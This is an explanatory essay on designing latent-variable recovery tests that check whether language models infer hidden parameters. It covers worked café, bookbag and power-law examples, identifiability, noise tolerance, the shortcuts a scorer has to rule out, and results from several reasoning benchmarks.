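# Latent-variable recovery as a test of language-model reasoning

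## What the test asks of a model

In a latent-variable recovery test, the designer picks a quantity, which statisticians call a latent variable or hidden parameter, and uses it to generate data. The designer then gives a language model only the data and asks for something else that depends on the same quantity. The model should first work out the hidden quantity and then calculate the answer from it. A correct answer alone does not show whether the model did this, and much of the work in designing these tests goes into finding out.

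Suppose a model is told that two coffees and a cake cost 11 at a café, and that one coffee and a cake cost 8. It must find the cost of four coffees and three cakes. The prices of a coffee and a cake are not given, so they are the hidden parameters. The orders differ by one coffee and the bills differ by 3, so a coffee costs 3, which leaves 5 for the cake. Four coffees and three cakes then cost 12 + 15 = 27. The two bills are the observations and 27 is the target. Working out the prices from the bills is called recovery, and the calculation of 27 that follows is called computation.

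The bills determine the prices exactly, but data are often consistent with more than one value of the hidden parameter, and then the best anyone can do is assign a probability to each. Psychologists in the 1960s used bookbags and poker chips to study how well people do this. Edwards (1965) describes the procedure in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, a report for the US Air Force. The experimenter had ten bags of 100 chips each, some mostly red and the rest mostly blue, and told the subjects how many bags were of each type and the exact proportions inside them. The experimenter then picked a bag at random and drew twenty chips from it one at a time, putting each back before drawing the next. After every draw, the subjects revised their estimate of the probability that the bag was mostly red.

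Suppose five of the bags are 70% red and five are 30% red, and the first three chips come out red, red, blue. A 70% bag produces that sequence with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, and a 30% bag produces it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. The two types were equally likely at the start, so the odds are now 7 to 3 that the bag is mostly red, which is a probability of 0.7. The next chip is red with probability 0.7 if the bag is mostly red and 0.3 if it is not. Weighting these by the probability of each type of bag gives an overall probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 that the next chip is red.

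Someone who ignored the bags and reported the share of red chips so far would say 0.67. The gap comes from what the observer knew beforehand, which can matter a great deal. In some of the sequences in Edwards's report, only three of the ten bags were mostly red. The starting odds of 3 to 7 then exactly cancel the 7 to 3 from the chips, so the probability of the red bag and the probability of a red chip are both 0.5. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, the order of the chips doesn't matter. With these two types of bag, only the number of reds minus the number of blues counts, so red, red, blue has the same effect as a single red.

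The five students in the study gave consistent but cautious estimates, well short of the theorem's, as if the bags were much closer to half and half than they were. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reported the same caution across three experiments and found that it did not lessen as the data accumulated. These subjects only had to judge which bag the chips came from. Asking about the next chip adds a second target, as *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) does in some of its tasks when it adapts the paradigm to language models. A cautious subject who gave the red bag a probability of 0.6 would, with correct arithmetic, give the next chip a 0.54 probability of being red. That answer would be wrong only because the estimate for the bag was too low.

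### The common structure

In both cases one hidden parameter produces the observations and the target alike. The prices fix the two old bills and also the new one; the bag supplies the chips already drawn and the chip to come. Observations are useful for predicting the target because they carry information about what the two have in common. The general rule is

P(y | x) = Σₕ P(y | h) × P(h | x)

Here x stands for the observations, h for a possible value of the hidden parameter and y for a possible value of the target. P means "the probability of", the vertical bar means "given", and Σₕ means the sum over every possible h. P(h | x) is the posterior, the probability of each value of the hidden parameter given the observations. P(y | h) is the probability of the target value y if the hidden parameter had the value h. Combining them gives P(y | x), the posterior predictive. For parameters that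 vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum, as in Stan's *Posterior predictive distribution*, a manual page for statistical software.

In the bookbag case h has two values, and the sum is the 0.58 calculated earlier. In the café case the posterior puts probability 1 on a single pair of prices, so only one nonzero term remains in the sum, and the posterior predictive puts probability 1 on a bill of 27. The posterior comes from Bayes' theorem, P(h | x) = P(x | h) × P(h) / P(x). P(h) is the prior, the probability of h before any observation, and P(x | h) is the probability of the observations given h. Dividing by P(x), the overall probability of the observations, makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

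The factor P(y | h) has no x in it, so the formula assumes that the observations are relevant to the target only through the hidden parameter. The experimenter met this condition by putting the chips back. A red chip kept out of the bag would be evidence about which bag it came from, but it would also leave one fewer red chip to draw.

### What the model has to work with

A language model receives the observations in its prompt, the text it is given before it responds. Learning a task from the prompt is called in-context learning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) contrasts this with learning that adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers set by training. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a prompt that states that Albert Einstein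 was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". The language model GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish", although the prompt did not state that the task was to give nationalities.

Their explanation has the same form as the bookbag calculation. The examples are observations, the hidden parameter is a "concept" that they share (here, the pattern of a short biography), and the model's prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt. Xie and colleagues proved that such a predictor becomes as accurate as possible as examples accumulate, provided that the training text comes from a particular family of statistical models and the right concept is distinct enough from the alternatives. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. A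 test can therefore use the posterior predictive as a standard for judging answers, but it would be a mistake to read it as a description of how the model works internally.

Models can also answer in two ways. In direct answering, the model gives its answer without writing out any reasoning. With a chain of thought, it writes out its reasoning before the answer, and the text of that reasoning is called a trace. Long traces have become common, and *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) describes models that use them to try alternatives and check intermediate steps before answering. On the café question, direct answering yields only "27", while a trace may well contain the price of a coffee.

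### What a right answer leaves open

Evaluators want to know how a model will do on problems they have not tried, which depends on how it reaches its answers. It might recall an answer stored from training, rely on resemblance to problems it has seen, or infer the hidden parameter and use it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation as reproducing a previously seen sequence almost word for word, an ability that typically survives only slight changes of wording. It defines comprehension as success that rests on learned associations and holds up under paraphrase. Familiarity can make comprehension hard to distinguish from reasoning. In the paper's example, a model that has seen three school mathematics questions of some type may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand may complete the next by habit. Café sums of this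 kind are common in school algebra, so a correct 27 from a current model is weak evidence of how it reached the answer.

It is also weak because a model can reach the target without working out any price. Four coffees and three cakes are the first order plus twice the second, so the total is 11 + 8 + 8 = 27. This is valid mathematics, but for this test it is a shortcut, meaning a way to reach the right target without recovering the hidden parameter. Wrong prices can also produce the right answer. If a model took coffee to cost 6 and cake to cost 1, it would get 24 + 3 = 27, even though those prices contradict both bills.

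More realistic tasks have the same weakness. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, studied models that recommend flights to a user whose preferences about price, duration, departure time and stops are hidden. The model sees which of three flights the user picked in earlier rounds and has to recommend one in the next. Many different sets of preferences favour the same flight, so a good recommendation is weak evidence of which preferences the model inferred. A model trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a model trained on the users' true choices. To find out whether the models differed in their estimates of the preferences or in how they used those estimates, Tsvilodub and colleagues had to examine the models' internal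 states.

Asking for the hidden parameter as well is an easier way to get some of this information. If a model gives 6 as the price of a coffee, that price is inconsistent with the bills, whatever the final answer. If it gives prices of 3 and 5, they match the bills, and anyone can then check that 27 follows from them. Nwadike and colleagues favour evaluating intermediate steps because very different procedures can produce the same final answer. However, correct prices don't show that the model used them to get 27, since it could add up the bills for that answer and work out the prices separately because they were requested.

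### Pattern matching and multi-step inference

Critics often say that a model is "only pattern matching". *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines pattern matching in a way that gives this claim testable predictions. Two fragments of input are interchangeable if swapping one for the other never changed the result in any context where both appeared in the training data, and if there were enough such contexts. Pattern matching is generalisation by swapping interchangeable fragments. An input is within what Chang and colleagues call coverage if a chain of these swaps connects it to a training example. Pattern matching provides no basis for answering inputs outside coverage.

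Chang and colleagues' simplest task has the same structure as the café problem. Two inputs determine an intermediate value, which combines with a third input to determine the output, just as two bills determine the prices, which combine with a new order to determine a new bill. Chang and colleagues chose the rules at random, so that arithmetic and general knowledge could not help, and trained small models from scratch. The models stayed at chance outside coverage, about one in fifty, however long they trained. Within coverage, they did better when more contexts had shown that two fragments were interchangeable. Making the model about twenty times larger did not change how fast the amount of data it needed grew with vocabulary size.

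Two of their findings complicate the contrast with inference. Models that succeeded inside coverage had internal states that grouped together inputs with the same intermediate value. So a pattern matcher may contain something that closely resembles the hidden parameter, and the definition depends on how far its success extends. The models also did poorly when one input affected the output both directly and through the intermediate value, as with the chips kept out of the bag. Training them to write down the intermediate value first reduced the problem but did not remove it.

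Multi-step inference also needs a concrete definition. For Nwadike and colleagues, reasoning is a search through intermediate steps in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the search has found so far. The café question hardly meets that standard, because the same two steps solve every version of it. A narrower requirement suits these tests better, namely that the answer should depend on the observations through the hidden parameter. An evaluator can check this by changing the bills. If the first bill rises from 11 to 12, both prices become 4 and the answer should change to 28, whereas a model that had memorised the original would still give 27. If different bills imply the same prices, the answer should stay the same. For example, if five coffees and a cake cost 20, and one coffee and two cakes cost 13, a coffee is still 3 and a cake 5, so four coffees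 and three cakes still cost 27.

Coverage is a property of the training data, which outside evaluators of commercial models seldom have, so they have to make items unfamiliar and judge roughly how well they have succeeded. Success on an unfamiliar item still does not prove recovery. Chang and colleagues list other ways to generalise beyond coverage, including using a general property of the rule. Adding up old bills is much like this, since it works whatever the prices are. It also passes the test of the changed bill, since 12 + 8 + 8 = 28. With the bills of 20 and 13, finding the prices is easier, because the new order is five-ninths of one old order plus eleven-ninths of the other.

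## Choosing the hidden parameters, the observations and the target

The shortcuts an item allows depend on the kind of rule behind it, as with the café bills, so a designer should choose the family of rules first. The designer then draws the hidden parameters at random, generates the observations from them and chooses a target. Finally, the designer uses a conventional solver, which fits equations or searches through possibilities, to confirm that the item has only one answer.

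### The power-law item

Power laws are a convenient family. They have the form y = A × x^(−b), where A is the value of y at x = 1 and the exponent b sets how steeply y falls as x grows. Suppose the random draw gives A = 100 and b = 2.3. The prompt includes the fact that y is a constant times a power of x, and the values of y at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 100, 20.31 and 7.99, but it does not state A or b.

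Any power of 1 is 1, so the first observation gives A = 100. The second gives 20.31 = 100 × 2^(−b). Taking natural logarithms (ln) gives b = ln(100/20.31) / ln 2 = 1.594/0.693 = 2.30. As a check, 100 × 3^(−2.3) is 7.99, which matches the third observation.

The designer can now ask for the curve's value at a given x, such as 100 × 2.1^(−2.3) = 18.15 at x = 2.1 or 0.84 at x = 8. The designer can also ask for the area under the curve from x = 1 to infinity, which is A/(b − 1) = 100/1.3 = 76.9.

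These targets differ in how much they depend on recovery. The answer at x = 2.1 is close to the observation at x = 2, so a model can get near it without the exponent. No observation is close to x = 8, but since 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, a model can start from 100 and multiply three times by 0.2031, the factor by which y shrinks whenever x doubles. That factor equals 2^(−b), so it is the hidden parameter in another form, and a scorer who searches the model's reasoning for "2.3" will miss it. Computing the area requires b itself, and no observation resembles the area.

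The random draw needs limits. The exponent b must be greater than 1, or the area is infinite. It also shouldn't be close to 2, because the familiar inverse-square law would then give nearly the right answer. With b = 2.05, for example, y at x = 8 is 1.41, and the inverse-square law gives 1.56. Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025) set similar limits in *InductionBench*, where a model is given pairs of strings, before and after rewriting, and has to state the rules that were applied. One such rule turns an "a" into a "b" whenever it follows a "b", so "aba" becomes "abb". Hua and colleagues generated the rules at random but excluded sets in which one rule contradicted another, made another redundant or could never apply.

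The solver looks for other target values that are consistent with the observations. For the power-law item, it can search a fine grid of parameter values, keep those that reproduce all three observations after rounding, and compute the target for each. With A at 100, the remaining exponents range from about 2.2996 to 2.3001, and all of them give 0.84 at x = 8.

If the family is finite, the solver can check every member. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) did this for 86 million short programs written for a miniature computer with five instructions. They ran the programs on a fixed set of inputs, recorded their outputs and gave shorter programs more prior weight. They can therefore compute the exact posterior predictive distribution for the next output, given any set of examples.

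### Identifiability

A hidden parameter is identifiable if the observations are sufficient to determine it, exactly or within a stated error. The observation at x = 1 cannot determine b, because y is 100 there whatever the exponent, so repeating it would not help. One observation at any other x fixes b. The third observation then tests the choice of function family. An exponential curve through the first two points would give 4.12 at x = 3, but the observed value is 7.99.

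All this depends on the prompt stating the family of functions. A quadratic curve also passes through all three points, and its value at x = 8 is 957. If the prompt didn't say that y is a constant times a power of x, 957 would be consistent with it, though few people would choose that curve. Hua and colleagues deal with this problem by giving the model the class of function, the alphabet and the width of the window, which is the number of neighbouring letters a rule can take into account. They also include a characteristic sample, a set of examples guaranteed to single out one function within the class. For an alphabet of "a" and "b" and a window of two letters, the six inputs a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb are enough.

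Without such a guarantee, a model can find a rule that fits everything it has seen and is still wrong. *INDUCTION* (2026) has models write a logical formula that fits several small example worlds and then tests it on new ones. Among GPT-5.4's formulas that fitted the original worlds, those about as long as the reference formula matched the new worlds 92.6% of the time, compared with 24.8% for longer formulas.

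The number of observations an item needs depends mainly on how many free parameters the rule has. Ganeshan (2026), in *Where Induction Runs Out*, fed integer sequences to a solver one term at a time and noted when it first found a formula that was more compact than the list of terms. The formulas were recurrences, which link each term to the r terms before it through coefficients that are polynomials of degree d in the term's position. The predicted number of terms is

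(r + 1)(d + 1) + r + 2

The product counts the unknown coefficients. The first r terms have too few predecessors to supply an equation, and the final 2 adds terms to guard against a formula fitting by coincidence. In the Fibonacci sequence, each term is the sum of the previous two, so r = 2, d = 0 and the solver needs seven terms. The predicted number of terms was exact for 41 of the 46 classical sequences that have such a formula, and off by one for the other five. Multiplying the Fibonacci numbers by a trillion did not change the number of terms needed.

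The count fails for sequences whose first terms also fit a simpler rule. If the block 0101010 repeats, the first seven digits alternate, and the solver cannot identify the true pattern until it has 17 terms. Ganeshan calls such an opening a deceptive prefix. He also ran the solver on 20,000 sequences from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Of those that fitted a recurrence at some point, about 90% fitted none at full length. A designer who shortens sequences from a catalogue therefore risks marking a model wrong for finding a rule that fits every term it was shown.

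#### Two laws with the same orbit

Sometimes no amount of data can identify the hidden law. In *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, Yuan and Liu (2026) consider an object moving around a fixed centre under one of two laws. The pull either weakens with the square of the distance or grows in proportion to the distance, as with a spring. In units where both pulls equal 1 at distance 1, an object that starts at that distance with speed 1, at right angles to the pull, follows the same circle with the same timing under either law. A recording of that orbit, however long and precise, cannot show which law produced it. Any weighted average of the two laws also produces this orbit, so there is a continuous range of candidates.

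Yuan and Liu's argument applies to any learner, so a more capable model would do no better. Telling the two laws apart requires a different observation. If the object starts from rest at distance 2, its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the inverse-square law and 2 under the spring law, so the two paths separate.

The case also shows why the solver has to check the hidden parameter and the target separately. A model can use either law to predict correctly where the object will be later on the same circle, so that item has one answer but doesn't test recovery. The orbit alone doesn't determine what happens after the release from distance 2, so even a perfect reasoner would have to guess.

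Hidden parameters can also be impossible to recover separately. In another of Yuan and Liu's examples, an unknown factor g multiplies the effect of a control signal and an unknown factor c multiplies the sensor's reading. The readings depend only on c × g, so no choice of signal reveals either factor. A reading taken at a known reference state determines c, and g can then be calculated from the product. An item with the rule y = p × q × x has the same fault if the designer asks for p.

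Designers can deliberately leave the observations ambiguous. *HypoSpace* (2025) uses tasks for which a program can list every hypothesis that fits the observations. It measures how many of a model's proposals are valid, how many are distinct and how much of the list they cover. This approach is better for testing the range of a model's ideas than for testing whether it found one particular number.

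### Noise and tolerance

The power-law observations are exact apart from rounding, so a tolerance of 1% is ample. If the designer adds noise, meaning random error in the observations, the tolerance has to grow. Suppose the model sees only x = 1 and x = 2, and the second value is 5% too high, at 21.32. The recovered exponent is then 2.23, and perfect arithmetic from there gives these answers:

| Target | Correct answer | Answer from the noisy data | Error |
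|---|---|---|---|
| y at x = 2.1 | 18.15 | 19.12 | 5% |
| y at x = 8 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 16% |
| Area from x = 1 to infinity | 76.9 | 81.3 | 6% |

The error at x = 8 is so large because getting from 1 to 8 takes three doublings, and the 5% compounds at each one (1.05³ ≈ 1.16).

A model that reasoned correctly would answer 0.97 at x = 8, so the accepted error there must exceed 16% but stay below the error of any shortcut. The inverse-square law gives 1.56, which is 87% too high, so a tolerance of 20% would work. At x = 2.1 the margin is much narrower. Correct reasoning can be 5.4% out, and if the reading at x = 2 happens to be 5% low, a model that repeats it is only 6.3% out, so with this much noise the target is useless for telling the two apart.

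Better observations help more than a generous tolerance. If each reading has an independent random error of typically 5%, readings at x = 1 and x = 2 give a typical error of about 18% at x = 8. Adding a reading at x = 3 and fitting a straight line to the logarithms reduces this to about 10%. Most of the gain comes from the wider spacing, since readings at x = 1 and x = 3 alone give nearly as small an error. For families without simple formulas, a designer can estimate the error by adding fresh noise to the observations a few thousand times, running the solver on each version and measuring how far its answers spread.

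Yuan and Liu calculate how much repeating an experiment helps in the orbit example. They assume a distance sensor whose readings have a standard deviation of 0.1. When the object starts from rest at distance 2, the two laws predict distances that differ by 0.138 at time 0.4. Choosing the law whose prediction is closer to the average reading is wrong about 25% of the time after one release and 0.3% after sixteen. If the experimenter repeats the circular orbit instead, the error stays at 50% regardless of the number of repetitions.

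Timing also matters, because getting the error down to 1% takes 179 releases with a reading at time 0.2 but only three with a reading at time 0.6. From a starting distance of about 1.03, however, the two laws predict the same reading at time 0.6, although the paths differ before then. A randomly drawn starting distance could fall near such a value, and the designer would not notice without running the solver.

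Designers can draw noise from real data instead of a bell curve. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built simulators from altered versions of published scientific laws. They fitted each altered law to the original data, removed local trends from the differences between fit and data, and resampled the results as noise. This keeps some of the irregularity of real measurements while the designer still knows the true law.

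### What makes an item harder

Recovery should be harder with more hidden parameters, fewer observations and a larger family of rules. Hua and colleagues tested these effects on six models from 2024 and early 2025. In their string tasks, an alphabet of s letters and a window of k letters give s^k contexts in which a rule could apply. The family consists of all the ways to choose n of these contexts for n rules. With four letters and three rules, widening the window from two letters to four increases the size of the family from 560 to about 2.8 million.

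The wider window was hard for every model. With four letters, three rules and a window of four, the strongest of the six models, o3-mini, found 63% to 73% of the rules, depending on the class of function. Its complete rule set reproduced all the examples for only one to three functions in ten, and the other five models' rule sets never did. Extra rules hurt performance only a little when the window and alphabet were small, but much more when they were larger.

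The size of the family is only part of the explanation. An alphabet of two letters and a window of two give 4 contexts, and doubling either the alphabet or the window raises that number to 16. Yet Hua and colleagues found that a wider window consistently hurt performance, while a larger alphabet often made little difference. The models seem to have struggled to keep track of longer contexts.

The share of functions for which a model's rules fitted all the examples fell steeply as distinct examples were added, almost to zero at four or five times the minimum number. Every prompt already contained the characteristic sample, so the added examples were redundant in principle and might have been expected to help. Repeating the original examples to make the prompt equally long did much less harm, so length was not the main cause. Some of the fall may come from the measure, since a rule that is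 slightly too narrow can fit a short list of examples and fail a longer one.

Ozelim and Zenil found a milder version of the same problem in newer models. They tested 105 model configurations, from small open models to GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, on programs of the kind described earlier. After eight examples, the models averaged 62% accuracy and the best reached 92%. The exact solver was 98% accurate after four examples and perfect after five. On the tasks it solved, the typical model used about two and a half times as many examples as the solver. Additional examples turned a wrong answer into a right one 13,702 times and a right answer into a wrong one 6,545 times. For the solver, these figures were 406 and 46, and it later corrected all 46 errors. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the solver had the miniature computer and the prior, while the prompt described neither.

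Ozelim and Zenil also graded every task by the number of examples the solver needs. The models' average accuracy was 69% on tasks where the solver needed none, because its prior alone gave the answer, and 53% where it needed one. Where the solver needed more, the models' accuracy stayed between 53% and 58%. Some tasks were reliably harder than others for the models, but their difficulty had little to do with how many examples the solver needed. A designer who wants items of graded difficulty should try them on models first, as well as counting parameters and observations.

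Richer rules still make problems harder. The 375 fully observed problems in *INDUCTION* come in six bands. Several frontier models solve nearly all of the simplest band, but scores drop sharply once the formulas involve more relational structure and the model has to reconcile more worlds. *NewtonBench* has 324 tasks with altered laws of physics. According to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), each of its 12 domains combines three levels of equation difficulty, three versions of the law and three levels of complexity in the surrounding system. This lets an evaluator tell whether a model struggles with the law itself or with extracting it from a larger system. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *DiscoverPhysics* that frontier models reach roughly 30% accuracy on the complex tasks and that minimal noise halved performance.

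### Supplied and chosen observations

A designer can let the model choose the observations instead of supplying them. In the power-law item, the model would pick a value of x and receive y. Two widely spaced values would be a good choice if the noise is a percentage of y. If the noise is a fixed amount, such as plus or minus 1, a reading at x = 100 is useless because y is only 0.0025 there. The designer also has to prevent the model from obtaining the target directly, since a model that can request y at x = 8 doesn't need to infer the exponent.

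Murphy (2026) points out in *Model Discovery Agent* that passive data typically cannot identify a model with latent variables, whereas intervening in the system can separate explanations that fit the passive data equally well. The orbit is a simple example. But when the language model chooses the observations, a wrong answer can result from poor experiments as well as poor inference.

Wiemann and colleagues designed their benchmark to tell these apart. It has 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics, such as forces that fade faster than any power of distance, hidden particles, or an attraction that periodically turns into repulsion. In each round, the model sets the starting positions, velocities and charges of test particles and the times at which to measure them. A simulator returns the results with 5% noise. After up to 16 rounds, the model submits an explanation in words and a program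 that predicts the motion.

To pass a world, the model being tested must produce a program whose squared error on new, noise-free trajectories is below 10% of their variance. Its explanation must also score at least 0.9 out of 1 from a language model applying an expert's marking scheme. In a second mode, the simulator draws the particles' starting conditions at random from a grid, and the model being tested only analyses the results.

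Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate of the eleven models, passing 26% of worlds on a single attempt and 50% at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%, respectively, and no open model passed more than 9% in five attempts. Both leading models did better with experiments they had chosen than with random ones, but choosing experiments made little difference for the open models.

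The two leading models also used additional rounds differently. Claude Opus 4.7 kept improving up to 16 rounds. GPT-5.5 was ahead at first, but its pass rate and explanations stopped improving after about four rounds, though its predictions kept getting more accurate. Wiemann and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-5.5 settled on a law early and then refined the numbers.

Two of Claude Opus 4.7's attempts at the same world show how much the result depends on the choice of measurements. The force in that world reverses direction periodically. In one attempt, the model noticed oscillating velocities, measured over longer times and found the reversal. In the other, it guessed early that the force was inversely proportional to distance, then measured over shorter and shorter times, over which a slowly varying force looks constant. Like further readings at x = 1 in the power-law item, these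 measurements did not help distinguish the possible laws, and the model ended up confident in the wrong one.

Wiemann and colleagues analysed the runs that failed the prediction threshold on 11 of the worlds, 30 by Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 by GPT-5.5. They attributed eight of the Claude Opus 4.7 failures and one of the GPT-5.5 failures mainly to experiments that did not distinguish between competing hypotheses. They attributed another six by Claude Opus 4.7 and nine by GPT-5.5 to never considering the right kind of law. These counts are rough because Claude Opus 4.7 classified the runs itself and had to assign a single cause to each.

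Choosing observations can also help a model cope with noise, because it can repeat measurements, which a model given a fixed list of observations cannot do. In a world with 26 particles, Claude Opus 4.7 still gave good explanations at a noise level of 50%, and in one run it planned long measurements and repeated trials to average out the errors. In a world with only two particles, scores collapsed once noise exceeded 20%.

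Huang and colleagues also test each of their 118 problems both with supplied data and with experiments the model chooses, but their scores don't allow the same comparison. With supplied data, the task is to predict real measurements better than published formulas do. With the simulator, where the model chooses the experiments, the task is to recover the hidden law, and the published form without the added terms earns half marks. GPT-6 scored 51% on prediction, about level with the best published formulas, and 72% on recovery. Its scores on individual problems had almost no correlation between the two settings (0.06). The choice of experiments might explain this, but the two settings also have different targets and true laws.

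Another way to isolate the effect of experiment choice is to give the same predictor data from differently chosen experiments. Murphy's system uses a language model to propose candidate laws and a statistical criterion to select the experiment on which their predictions differ most. For comparison, he had a language model predict outcomes directly from the accumulated data, once with experiments it had chosen and once with experiments the criterion had chosen. Because the predictor is the same, any difference in accuracy comes from the data.

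Supplying the observations is the safer default for a test of recovery, because the designer can confirm in advance that they determine the answer. When the model chooses its own observations, the designer can run the solver afterwards on the data the model collected. If the solver recovers the hidden parameter, the data were sufficient, and any error in the model's answer came from its inference. If several values still fit the data, the experiments were inadequate, and even a correct answer must have involved some luck or prior knowledge.

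## Ruling out answers copied from similar examples or familiar laws

A model can come close to some of the power-law item's targets without working out the exponent. It might adapt the answer from the most similar observation (neighbour-based answering). It might also apply a familiar rule from its training data (a recalled law) instead of the rule that the observations support. The obvious candidate is the inverse-square law, which describes how gravity and light weaken with distance.

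A designer can work out in advance what each shortcut would answer:

| Target | Correct answer | Inverse-square law through the nearest observation | Copy of the nearest observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| y at x = 2.1 | 18.15 | 18.42 | 20.31 |
| y at x = 8 | 0.84 | 1.12 | 7.99 |
| Area from x = 1 to infinity | 76.9 | 100 | none |

At x = 2.1, the inverse-square law gives 20.31 × (2/2.1)² = 18.42, an error of 1.5%. A tolerance of 1% would only just reject that answer, and noisy data would require a wider one, so in practice this target would not expose a model that assumed the inverse-square law. At x = 8, the same method gives 7.99 × (3/8)² = 1.12, which is 34% too high, and copying the nearest observation gives an answer almost ten times too high. For the area, an inverse-square curve through the first observation gives 100, which is 30% too high, and the observations include no area to copy.

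The area is a weaker target than the table suggests, though. An inverse-square curve through the second observation has an area of 81.2, only 6% too high. In the earlier example with 5% noise, correct reasoning led to 81.3, so a scorer could not tell the two apart. A model could also join the three observations with straight lines and take the area beneath them. That gives 74.3, only 3% too low, because the lines overstate the area up to x = 3 by almost as much as they leave out beyond it. A tolerance of 1% rejects both answers when the data are exact. For noisy data, the value at x = 8 is the better target, because the inverse-square law gives 1.56, 1.27 or 1.12 there, depending on which observation the model starts from, and all three are at least 34% too high.

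### Answers adapted from a nearby example

The best-known evidence that models answer from neighbouring examples comes from *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which showed models short lists of digits before and after a hidden rule transformed them. One rule turns [A, B, C] into [B + C, B + C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. Others copy or swap elements, overwrite them with a constant, or multiply them by one number and add another. A program generated the rules at random and could produce any number of examples from each.

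The models did two tasks with the same examples. In rule induction, which tests recovery, they had to state the rule. In example inference, they had to produce a target by transforming a new list. With five examples of three-element lists, GPT-4o stated the right rule 41% of the time and transformed the new list correctly 68% of the time. Claude 3.5 scored 44% and 79%. So on at least 27% of items, GPT-4o gave the right list but not the right rule. Example inference scores were higher for nearly every combination of model, list length and format, although GPT-4 with eight-element lists did slightly better at stating the rule (46% against 42%).

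Stating a rule may simply be harder than answering one question. To check this, Li and colleagues took 100 items with three examples each and changed one example so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50% to 13% on rule induction and from 66% to 15% on example inference, relative losses of 74% and 77%. Claude 3.5's relative losses were 81% and 66%. They conclude that example inference is no easier to guess than rule induction.

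The check shows that the models were using the examples, but it doesn't show that the two tasks are equally hard. A stated rule has to be right for every list, not just the one the model is asked to transform. For example, a model that saw [3, 3, 7] become [10, 10, 7] and wrongly concluded that the last element always turns into 7 would fail rule induction but still transform [3, 4, 7] correctly.

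In a second experiment, Li and colleagues added examples one at a time and recorded how many the model needed before it first stated the right rule, and how many before it first transformed a fixed test list correctly. If the model used the rule to get the answer, it should be able to state the rule no later than it gives the correct answer. For the great majority of 100 five-element items, the correct answer came first. This could also happen if the model had a partly correct rule or got lucky, since a single correct guess counts as its first correct answer.

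A comparison of prompts is harder to explain away. GPT-4o transformed 76% of lists correctly when it answered directly, but 56% when the prompt told it to write down a rule and then apply it. The share of correct rules was 46% in both cases. If the direct answers had come from the rules GPT-4o could write, they should not have been so much better than the answers it got by applying them.

Li and colleagues then varied how close the examples were to the test list. They defined the distance between two lists as the largest difference between corresponding elements, so [3, 3, 7] and [3, 4, 7] are 1 apart. Near examples were within 1 of the test list. In far examples, every element differed from its counterpart in the test list by more than 1. Given five examples of five-element lists, GPT-4o was 84% accurate when all were near, 49% when all were far and 66% when they were drawn at random. The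 ranking was the same with three or eight examples, and when the task involved trades, code or letters instead of lists.

The rules were of the same kind in all three conditions, so a model that had found them would have scored about the same in each. This result is good evidence that near examples help, but weaker evidence about how they help. A model that found a slightly wrong rule from near examples would also tend to be right near them and wrong elsewhere. Consistent with this, after GPT-4o had answered one list correctly with near examples, its accuracy on other lists within 1 of that list could exceed 90%, but was only around 50% in one setting when the new lists came from the whole range. GPT-4o was not merely copying, because it got about half of the questions with far examples right, and copying would almost never work on those.

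These models mostly answered without long reasoning, and newer ones are much better at stating rules. *NewtonBench* requires a model to submit the law itself, so a lucky prediction doesn't count. GPT-4.1, which answers without an extended reasoning phase, scored 6% on it, while GPT-5, which has one, scored 76%. The conclusion that language models are poor at reasoning from rules therefore describes the models of 2024 better than those of 2026. But a model that can find a rule may still rely on a similar example when one is available, and scores for stating laws don't measure how often this happens.

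A designer can measure how much the model being tested relies on nearby examples by adding one. In the power-law item, the observations at x = 1, 2 and 3 already determine the exponent. A fourth at x = 7.5, where y is 0.97, adds no information about the rule but is close to the target at x = 8. If accuracy rises sharply with the fourth observation, the model was not reliably computing the answer from the exponent.

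### Familiar laws in unfamiliar worlds

If the target is far from the observations, a model can't find the answer by copying a similar example, but it can still apply a law it remembers. To prevent this, the test can change the law so that the familiar version gives the wrong answer, as the exponent of 2.3 does. Neutral variable names such as "setting" and "reading" also help, because calling x a distance and y a force suggests the inverse-square law before the model has looked at any numbers.

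*NewtonBench* alters 12 well-known laws, including Newton's law of gravitation, Hooke's law for springs and the law of radioactive decay. It changes each law one or two steps at a time by replacing an operation or a number. In real gravity, the force is proportional to m₁ × m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. One easy version changes the exponent of r to 1.5. The medium version also squares the product of the masses, and the hard version replaces that product with their sum, which gives (m₁ + m₂)² / r^1.5. *NewtonBench* adjusts the units of the proportionality constant to keep the equation dimensionally consistent.

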